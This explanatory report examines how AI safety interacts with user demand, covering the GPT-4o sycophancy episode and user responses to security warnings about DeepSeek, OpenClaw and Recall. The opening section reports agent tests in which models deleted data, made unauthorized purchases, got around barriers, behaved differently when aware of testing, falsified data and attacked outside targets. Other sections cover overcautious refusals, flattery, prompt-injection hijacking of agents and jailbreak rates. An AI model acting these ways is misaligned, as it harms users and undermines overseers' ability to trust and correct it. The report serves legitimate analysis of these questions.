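OpenAI also compared how Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, behave as agents. Astra is more capable, and OpenAI restricted access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at release. In the largest comparison, the company had each model continue 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, using simulated tools. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. Other tests used workplace tasks designed to lead the models into mistakes, including unauthorized purchases.

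| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in 54,218 coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Bad outcomes in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the default rules on asking for confirmation | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Attempts to get around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Coding tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Most of these improvements protect the user. Nobody wants an agent that makes purchases without asking, so here safety and usefulness go together.

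The last row calls for caution, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real work. OpenAI repeated the comparison after removing tasks where either model's reasoning showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But a model can detect a test without its reasoning showing this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo still concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often mentioned being tested and Apollo had only three days for its tests.

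In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed. This fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. OpenAI also found misbehaviour harder to detect by reading Astra's reasoning than by reading that of earlier models.

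Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* argues that safety training makes models less useful. It relies on a test of whether models will help a dictator, in which Claude Fable 5 resisted 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick resisted none. But the test contains only harmful scenarios, so it can't show that Fable 5 refuses too many legitimate requests. More capable models mostly resist more in the essay's table, though many of the capability scores are estimates. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an exception, with strong coding scores and only 12% resistance, so developers can evidently build a capable model with or without strong resistance.

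Greater capability can lead to more refusals, because helping with a harmful request can do more damage. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the damage if the model helps with a harmful request, and B the loss from refusing a harmless one. A developer who weighs both losses should have the model refuse when pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p > B / (B + H). If B is $1 and H is $99, the cut-off is 1%. If a more capable model raises H to $9,999, the cut-off falls to 0.01%, and the model will refuse more harmless requests unless it has also become better at recognising them.

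Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some that didn't seem related to cybersecurity. It said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. A model can therefore be better than its predecessor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and still launch with stricter filters.

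### Anger at safety or at mistakes

Users may be angry because they dislike safety measures, or because the measures stop them from doing harmless things. Pasch's data partly support the second explanation. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that received ethical refusals, and many of these were about things like jokes or cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts lost 55% of their comparisons, compared with 43% for flagged ones. These figures imply that about three quarters of the votes lost by ethical refusals came from unflagged prompts, though the tool probably misses some harmful requests.

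But refusals of flagged prompts still won only 11% of the time. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found in *Let Them Down Easy!* that people dislike justified refusals. They assigned 480 Americans a motive, such as collecting jokes for a coffee-table book or looking for jokes to offend people with, and asked them to rate a chatbot's replies. Participants preferred full answers whichever motive they had, and those playing a malicious user reacted more negatively to a refusal than those playing an innocent one. The participants were role-playing, and the study didn't ask the people whom the jokes might offend.

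The wording of a refusal also mattered. Replies that gave general information but left out usable details, without disclosing the omission, had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. This approach may work less well once users find out about the omissions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that it took a backlash for Anthropic to promise to tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns.

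A lot of users' anger at AI models has nothing to do with safety. In April, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from heavy users who said Claude was ignoring instructions and making more mistakes on complex work.

Some of the anger at refusals comes from mistaken refusals, and some comes from correct ones. Developers can reduce mistaken refusals by making models and filters more accurate, which need not help anyone do harm. But they can't satisfy someone who objects to a correct refusal without giving that person the harmful help. A thumbs-down looks the same either way, so a company that trains on users' ratings without separating the two cases will also weaken the refusals that protect other people.

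## GPT-4o and the demand for flattering answers

Training on users' ratings can also teach a model to flatter people. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. Test users had liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. When it replaced GPT-4o in August with a more capable and less flattering model, some users wanted the old one back.

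### How the April update passed its tests

For the April update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals it used in training. It also changed the model's memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how the combined signals can favor flattery. A user asks whether he should quit his job to sell candles. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5w and 0.6 + 0.9w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w is above 0.5, even if nobody at the company wants flattery.

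Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Staff who tested HH by hand liked it less. OpenAI said some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that might have settled the question, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

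OpenAI went ahead with the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". This is a documented case of user feedback outweighing a doubt about safety, but it is weaker evidence that demand makes companies release sooner. OpenAI did not mention a deadline or a rival's launch in either of its public accounts, and the ratings helped it decide which version to release rather than when to release it.

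### The withdrawal

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, and the process took about 24 hours.

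OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That can only be part of the explanation, because HH also did well on daily return rates, which cover a longer period than a click on one answer. People may keep returning to a chatbot that gives bad advice if they enjoy the advice.

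The complaints do not prove that most users disliked HH. People on social media shared its most absurd answers, while the test users had judged its answers to their own questions. OpenAI said its data from the first weekend, including user feedback, also showed a problem, but it gave no figures.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman acknowledged that ChatGPT had become "too sycophant-y and annoying" over more than one update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. Here the company put capability ahead of reducing flattery, though it is unclear whether anyone expected users to leave over weaker maths.

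### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that consumer accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a protest with several motives. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others said the change had broken their work routines, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper, less capable models. So some protesters were demanding capability. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that several people said they had cancelled, but did not report how many subscribers OpenAI lost.

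Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers and said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August, all paying users could select it again without turning on a special setting, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

The protest doesn't fit well with the claim that users choose the most capable model. Altman said GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o in every respect, including reasoning and writing, but some people who had GPT-5 asked for the older model because of how it talked to them.

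Many other users had never looked for the most capable model. Before GPT-5, subscribers could switch from GPT-4o to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and are better at hard questions. Willison (2025) quoted figures from Altman showing that only 7% of Plus subscribers used one on a given day. After the launch, that share rose to 24%, and the share among free users rose from under 1% to 7%. Some people may have avoided reasoning models because of usage limits or slower answers, but the jump suggests that many users take the model they are given.

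### How many people wanted GPT-4o

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. Developers kept access through the API.

If the 0.1% refers to daily users, it represents roughly 390,000 people, based on Charles River Associates' estimate of ChatGPT's daily audience. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. A user quoted by Fortune (2026) wrote that every model could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

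These users were a very small part of the market, but 0.1% understates the demand for GPT-4o. By then, only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to pick it from a sub-menu for each new chat. If about 5% of users pay, 0.1% of all users is about 2% of subscribers. OpenAI had also made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer in response to the protest, so some people who missed GPT-4o's manner could get something like it from the newer models.

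A much larger group may have mildly liked GPT-4o's style. Altman estimated that fewer than 1% of users had "unhealthy relationships" with ChatGPT, but said hundreds of millions of others had got used to its validation and support. His remarks appear in MEXC's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Concedes GPT-5 Was a Misfire, Bets on GPT-6*, a repost of a Decrypt article.

The people at risk were also a small share of a very large number of users. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, and of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million. These figures do not measure the harm GPT-4o did, because OpenAI collected them after replacing it as the default model, and some of these people would have been ill without a chatbot.

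Other evidence concerns GPT-4o more directly, but it consists of individual cases, which don't show the model's average effect. The Human Line Project, a support group, said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had compiled involved GPT-4o. In early 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. But a man in Arizona told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

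In October 2025, Altman said that GPT-4o was causing some users harm but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. People briefed on the decision to retire it told the Journal that OpenAI had found its potential for harm difficult to contain. Users' demand thus kept a model that the company considered harmful to some people on sale for about six more months. The usual claim about demand and release dates leaves out this effect on when a model is withdrawn.

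### A safer chatbot and fewer visits

OpenAI's managers had reason to think flattery was good for business. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Journal that staff credited the model with contributing to large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. When OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic, people used it less, according to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), and the company spent much of the second half of 2025 looking for ways to raise usage without causing the same problems.

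In a "Code Orange" message in October, Nick Turley said that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He also wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". That month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could act more like a friend again, and OpenAI let customers choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

These reports are good evidence of what managers believed, but not of how many users OpenAI lost by reducing flattery. ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer, while Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, so competition from Gemini could explain much of the problem. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides flattery. An A/B test of two versions that differed only in flattery could isolate its effect, but the press reports include no such result. Platformer's columnist discloses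 that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

### An experiment with extra flattery

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people want more flattery than chatbots already give them. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 American adults through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The sample was close to the adult population in sex and race, but it was younger and better educated. In the sample, 59% had a college degree, compared with 34% of American adults.

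Each participant did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as choosing an investment, estimating a tax bill or deciding how much money to give a stranger. After reading a task, they said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first talked for two and a half to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one. The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the flattering one was also told to help users feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each chat ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The researchers assigned all of this at random, and participants did not know which version they had.

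The extra instruction worked. In the average conversation, 77% of the considerations the flattering chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 62% for the ordinary one.

After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was on a scale of 1 to 5. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect, which gave everyone some reason to answer honestly.

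| Effect on participants' response | More flattering instead of ordinary | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share wanting the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

The 1.5-point drop for extra flattery was small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.1 to +0.1 points. The extra flattery may therefore have had no effect on people's choices, but the interval almost rules out a preference for the more flattering chatbot.

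GPT-5.2's advantage was nearly four times as large. People who didn't know which model they were using preferred the newer one to the model that others had petitioned to keep. The 5.6 points don't measure only demand for capability, because the two models also write differently, and few people would become attached to a chatbot by using it to estimate a tax bill.

Participants may have found the flattering version less useful because it gave them less information. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average decisions of people who leaned towards a high number and people who leaned towards a low one. A chatbot that only pushed people further in the direction they already leaned should widen this gap. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot lowered the high-leaning group's decisions by 0.11 and raised the low-leaning group's by 0.10, which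 reduced the gap to about 0.81. With the flattering chatbot, the gap was about 1.00, almost the same as without a chat.

Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had wrongly predicted that AI advice would widen the gap. The ordinary chatbot sided with users but also gave them facts and counterarguments, and it made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The flattering version stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often.

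Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. All 102 gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but the researchers found no significant trend towards more one-sided answers since 2024. They suggest that companies may already provide about as much validation as users want.

The experiment had no chatbot that was less flattering than usual, so it leaves open whether people would like a franker one even more or stop using it. The chats lasted a few minutes and most tasks were economic decisions, whereas GPT-4o's most serious problems arose among people who spent hours a day discussing their lives with it. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may have stronger effects when the topic is closer to a person's identity.

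### Experiments in which flattering answers won

Other researchers have found that people prefer flattering chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had participants either read hypothetical answers or talk to a live model. In both studies, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also had more trust in its competence and integrity.

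In the same research, people who got sycophantic answers were less willing to repair a conflict with another person. Flattery mostly harms the user, but in these cases it also harms the other person, who did not choose the chatbot.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. They then chose which one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third it would have got if people had chosen at random.

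People who chose the flattering chatbot were more likely to say their chatbot had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. So people can want a flattering chatbot for company without believing it gives better advice, and a question about usefulness would miss this kind of demand.

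### What could reconcile the results

The simplest explanation for the different results is that the studies tested different levels of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already sycophantic model with an even more sycophantic one. People may like some flattery but dislike too much of it.

Suppose a chatbot's level of flattery, f, runs from 0 to 10 and its appeal is 25 − (f − 5)². Its appeal then peaks at f = 5.

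| Chatbot (invented) | Flattery | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 9 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 25 |
| Gushing | 8 | 16 |

People prefer a gushing chatbot to a blunt one, but they prefer an ordinary chatbot to the gushing one. Researchers measuring the same tastes can therefore find that people want more flattery or less, depending on which chatbots they compare.

Two experiments that varied the level of flattery support this pattern. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people used an ordinary chatbot, an "objective" one, or one of two sycophantic ones. The ordinary chatbot had the highest average satisfaction, at 4.41, while the objective one scored 3.76. Participants also found the objective one the least respectful. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged answers that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose from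 critical to neutral or mildly affirming answers, then fell for sycophantic ones.

If this pattern is general, competition for users would discourage companies from making chatbots much more flattering than they are now, or much franker, even where frankness would serve users better. A company that removed most of the validation from its model could expect lower ratings, as OpenAI seems to have found in 2025.

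The topic may matter too. In the five-level experiment, the one exception to the pattern was conflict in a personal relationship, where people found the most extreme flattery warmer again. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were keener to consult a chatbot about complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less keen when the task was moral. A chatbot that just agrees is less useful to someone who wants the right answer to a tax question, but the same person may mainly want support after an argument with a partner. In the three-chatbot experiment, however, the preference for flattery did not vary significantly with the topic people chose to discuss, so topic probably doesn't explain everything.

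Flattery also works less well when users notice it. In the five-level experiment, perceived sycophancy rose especially sharply between affirming and sycophantic answers, around the point where ratings began to fall. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that people who expect a chatbot to take their side can discount its support. In their experiment, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly, perhaps because people new to chatbots took more of the praise at face value.

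None of these explanations fully accounts for HH. People publicly mocked its extreme flattery, yet test users preferred it and came back to it more often. Perhaps each test user saw only a few flattering answers, and the pattern became obvious only when thousands of people compared their conversations. Averages can also hide differences between users. A chatbot that mildly annoys most users but strongly attracts a few could lose a typical side-by-side vote and still raise total usage if those few spend hours a day with it.

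### First ratings and later interest

The experiments above mostly measured people's reactions within minutes of reading an answer. People who follow flattering advice may find out weeks later that it was bad, and they will not go back and change their thumbs-up.

Return rates cover a longer period, but they measure how much people use a chatbot, not whether it helps them. In late 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have been a cause of loneliness or a result of it. Either way, a company that counts every extra daily visit as a success will sometimes be counting visits from people who are doing badly.

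*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026), a registered trial, should help separate what people like at first from what they would like if they knew more. The plan was for 800 American adults to answer multiple-choice questions about English and maths, or about politically sensitive facts. On 30 of the questions, participants would see an AI answer, which might be right or wrong and might agree or disagree with their own, and rate it from zero to five stars. The registration includes no results.

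Half of the participants would learn the correct answer before rating the AI's, and the other half afterwards. People may like agreement because they take it as a sign that the AI is right, in which case wrong answers that agree with them should lose their advantage once people know the truth. Or they may enjoy agreement for its own sake, in which case some of the advantage should remain. Better information would reduce the demand for flattery only in the first case.

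Caprini and colleagues also planned to measure how much people would pay for an AI that fits their ratings, and whether a more agreeable AI makes them overestimate how well they will do on ten further questions. Every question has a known answer, so the researchers can reveal the truth within seconds. But a person who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may not know for years whether the advice was good.

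## DeepSeek, OpenClaw and Windows Recall: what users do about security warnings

Security researchers can sometimes warn people about a danger before it harms them. If users avoid a product after such a warning, some of their apparent indifference to safety comes from a lack of information. Three AI products drew warnings while people were deciding whether to use them: DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot; OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers; and Recall, a Microsoft feature that takes screenshots. DeepSeek and OpenClaw spread widely anyway, but Microsoft postponed Recall before the public could try it.

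### DeepSeek

DeepSeek launched its free app in January 2025. The app reached first place in Apple's App Store on 26 January, and people downloaded it 16 million times in its first 18 days, compared with 9 million for ChatGPT, according to Gulf News' *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India*. Visits to DeepSeek's website rose from 88,200 on 9 November 2024 to 8.2 million on 25 January, according to Similarweb data in TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*. Visits peaked at 49 million on 28 January and fell to 29.2 million by 31 January, according to the copy of that article on Techbhaijan (2025).

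The warnings came in the same week. On 29 January, the security company Wiz said it had found DeepSeek data that anyone could access over the internet. Krebs on Security (2025) also reported concerns about the iPhone app and listed organisations that had restricted DeepSeek, including the US House of Representatives, the Pentagon and NASA. Italy and Taiwan had moved to ban it.

South Korea has the most detailed figures on DeepSeek usage. In Bloomingbit's *"Privacy Concerns"... China's DeepSeek Usage Plummets Amid Warnings*, a Korea Economic Daily reporter attributed a sharp drop in usage to security worries and bans.

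| Date in 2025 | DeepSeek's daily users in Korea | New installs of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 191,556 | 171,257 |
| 29 January | 132,781 | 67,664 |
| 4 February | 74,688 | 20,452 |

The timing only partly fits that explanation. Daily users had already dropped to 96,751 by 30 January, which accounts for about 81% of the total fall. The interior ministry did not ask public bodies to be careful with generative AI until 4 February. Wiz's finding came earlier, but by then visits to DeepSeek's website were also falling worldwide. 28 January was during the Lunar New Year holidays, when many Koreans had time to try a new app.

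The install figures also suggest that many users were just curious. New installs on 28 January equalled 89% of that day's users, so most people were probably opening the app for the first time, and many people who try an app never return. If everyone who installed DeepSeek opened it the same day, there were 191,556 − 171,257 = 20,299 returning users on 28 January and 74,688 − 20,452 = 54,236 on 4 February. Returning users would then have more than doubled while total users fell by 61%. But the increase disappears if fewer than about 77% of installers opened the app that day, so these figures don't show whether regular use grew or fell.

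ChatGPT gained about 134,000 daily users in Korea between the same two dates, more than DeepSeek lost. It had also grown while DeepSeek was rising, so many Koreans may have tried both. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from around 1.5 million at the turn of the year to 1.8 million in the week of 27 January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads*.

On 17 February, DeepSeek paused downloads in South Korea while it worked with the authorities on privacy, according to an AP report published by PBS, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*. ChatGPT's daily users rose 9% from the day before, but that day was a Sunday, so part of the rise may have been people going back to work. People who already had DeepSeek could keep using it, according to DW's *DeepSeek* (2025). Tracking how many did would have been a better test of how people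 respond to an official warning than counting downloads, which were no longer possible.

Elsewhere, DeepSeek kept a large audience. By February it was the second most popular AI app on mobile, with 15% of ChatGPT's mobile user base, according to *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a ranking by the investment firm a16z. Its users were slightly more engaged than Claude's.

In September 2025, the US standards agency NIST published a more detailed warning, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common technique for getting around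 safety training, the DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The US government had an interest in this result, and the announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

NIST added that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January. That growth came before the evaluation, so it can't show how people responded to it, though it did come after months of bad publicity about DeepSeek's handling of data. However, developers who run a downloaded model on their own computers don't have to send data to DeepSeek, so they could take the privacy warnings seriously and still use the model. They would remain exposed to hijacking, the problem NIST measured.

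Chinese models as a group kept gaining users, though DeepSeek's own share could have fallen. In early February 2026, the Chinese models among the top nine on OpenRouter, a marketplace used by developers, processed more text than the American ones for the first time, according to HSBC figures reported in *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026).

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025. This free software turns an existing language model into an agent. The user chooses the model, connects it to email, calendars and files, and sends it instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that the agent needs passwords or digital keys for the user's accounts. Some users went further, including one on Reddit who was arranging a phone number for the agent and a debit card "with access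 to capital".

The warnings began almost immediately. Security experts told Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, that users could grant more authority than they realised, and that attackers could hijack an agent with instructions hidden in the material it read. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said this was hard to fix because wider access makes an agent both more appealing to use and more dangerous. Gordon reported that people had already tricked OpenClaw agents into uploading financial information, and that other agents had deleted emails and code.

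By 31 January 2026, the security company Censys had found more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the public internet, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. Exposed installations are easier to attack, but the count doesn't measure how many had been hacked.

Stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and bookmark projects they like, are a rough measure of OpenClaw's growth. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had 85,000 stars by late January. It had more than 360,000 in May and more than 370,000 in August. Most of the growth came after the first warnings, and it later slowed sharply. People can star a project without installing it, so these figures measure interest better than use.

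*China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reported that on 10 March the country's cyber emergency agency called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile". The next day, people lined up at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing to have OpenClaw installed on their laptops. Tencent hosted another installation event on 21 March.

But these people were not necessarily defying official advice. The Chinese government told state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. For everyone else, it published "six dos and six don'ts", including installing official updates and limiting the agent's access, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). Local governments were also offering grants to businesses that built on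 OpenClaw.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied what users cared about after installing OpenClaw. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from late January to late April 2026. An AI model selected the 73,093 that described first-hand experience and labelled the main concern in each. About 72% were mainly about whether the agent worked reliably, what it could do on its own, or what it cost. About 10% were mainly about what the agent could reach and who controlled that access.

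The other nine in ten may still have considered security, because each post got one main label, and a complaint about cost that also mentioned security could count only as a complaint about cost. People whom the warnings had put off altogether would mostly be missing from the data. The comparison also counts posts rather than people, and a few users may have written many of them.

Some posts describe keeping the product but limiting what it can do, which adoption figures don't show. One user ran OpenClaw on a rented server so that it couldn't reach their files. Another planned to use only models on their own computer for internal material. When users wrote about risk, they mostly described the access they had granted, not damage they had suffered. Safeguards could also annoy people. One user asked how to stop the agent from requesting permission for things they had already told it to do.

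Ordinary users may also struggle to act on a warning. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) argues that security reports often use jargon that keeps people from even recognising the risks. In that case, some people who keep an unsafe setup would change it if they knew how.

In February 2026, OpenClaw's makers began scanning every add-on in the project's marketplace, blocking malicious ones and labelling suspicious ones. They warned on OpenClaw's blog that the scans were "not a silver bullet". Between 10 January and 30 April, the project received 1,309 security reports, of which it published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, Steinberger wrote in a later post there. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. If those judgments are right, users have some reason to discount alarming reports, though the project was judging complaints about its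 own product.

Steinberger said of the early warnings that "People used it anyway". Yet he accepted changes that took some features away from regular users. He explained that most of the extra protection dealt with threats in shared set-ups. Most users never face these threats, he said, but those who do were now running OpenClaw "in production", or for real work. The pressure to make OpenClaw safer thus seems to have come largely from researchers and companies, rather than from individual users leaving.

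In August 2026, OpenClaw's makers released version 2.0, a redesign for new users that focused on ease of use and was simpler to install. It included a sandbox, an isolated space for running untrusted code, but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register. An outside audit the next month confirmed 24 faults, none critical, and the makers fixed all those that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).

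### Who delayed Windows Recall?

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of its new Copilot+ PCs, due on 18 June. Recall would take a picture of the screen every few seconds and store it on the computer, so the owner could search for anything they had seen. The announcement met "swift backlash from customers and security experts", according to SC Media's *Microsoft's AI Recall feature postponed to address security concerns*. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Postpones AI Recall Release* (2024) reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said an attacker could easily steal the whole history of what someone had done on their PC.

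Microsoft responded in two steps, described in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). On 7 June, it promised that Recall would stay off unless the owner turned it on, and that users would have to prove their identity before viewing the pictures. It also added encryption. On 13 June, it removed Recall from the launch and said that volunteer testers would get it first. Microsoft released Recall more widely in April 2025, still as an opt-in feature.

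The public didn't have Recall yet, so users couldn't have forced this delay by leaving. They could only complain or threaten not to buy the new computers. Microsoft acknowledged hearing "a clear signal" before the release and attributed the first changes to customer feedback. It said it postponed Recall to meet its standards for quality and security, while Campus Technology attributed the delay to continuing negative feedback.

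There is less evidence of pressure from the other groups. Microsoft did not mention any order from a regulator. It did reassure business customers that their IT administrators could disable the pictures on work computers and could not enable them for an employee. That suggests Microsoft had these customers in mind, but not that they demanded a delay. Most likely, researchers found a specific fault, customers joined in the criticism, and Microsoft, which had said only weeks earlier that security was its top priority, decided that launching on time would damage trust in the product.

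Expected demand therefore delayed Recall's release. Waiting cost Microsoft fairly little, since it could sell the new computers without the feature. A company whose main product is the model would have more to lose by waiting. The episode shows how Microsoft reacted to criticism, but not how many people would have used the original version.

### Why the warnings had different effects

Price doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek's app and OpenClaw were free, and Recall came with the computer, though many OpenClaw users paid for the model it ran on.

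Whether people had chosen the product probably mattered more. People sought out DeepSeek and OpenClaw, and anyone worried about them could stay away. Microsoft was adding Recall to computers that people would buy for other reasons, so critics had more reason to demand changes. The economist Albert Hirschman called staying away "exit" and demanding changes "voice". A company can easily overlook exit by cautious people when its product is gaining thousands of users a day, but it learns from public complaints before a launch what people object to.

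Users also had more to lose by restricting OpenClaw than by rejecting Recall. Someone who cut off OpenClaw's access to their email would lose much of what had attracted them to it, while nobody outside Microsoft's tests had come to depend on Recall.

People could also easily picture what might go wrong with Recall, because they know what has been on their own screens. DeepSeek users can't see what happens to their conversations after sending them. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, 2025), a study of more than 2.5 million posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, found that some users actively protected their data, while others put convenience first or felt resigned to sharing it. Visible harm did have some effect in OpenClaw's case. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* reports that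 a backlash from "lobster victims", named after the software's red logo, prompted Chinese regulators to act.

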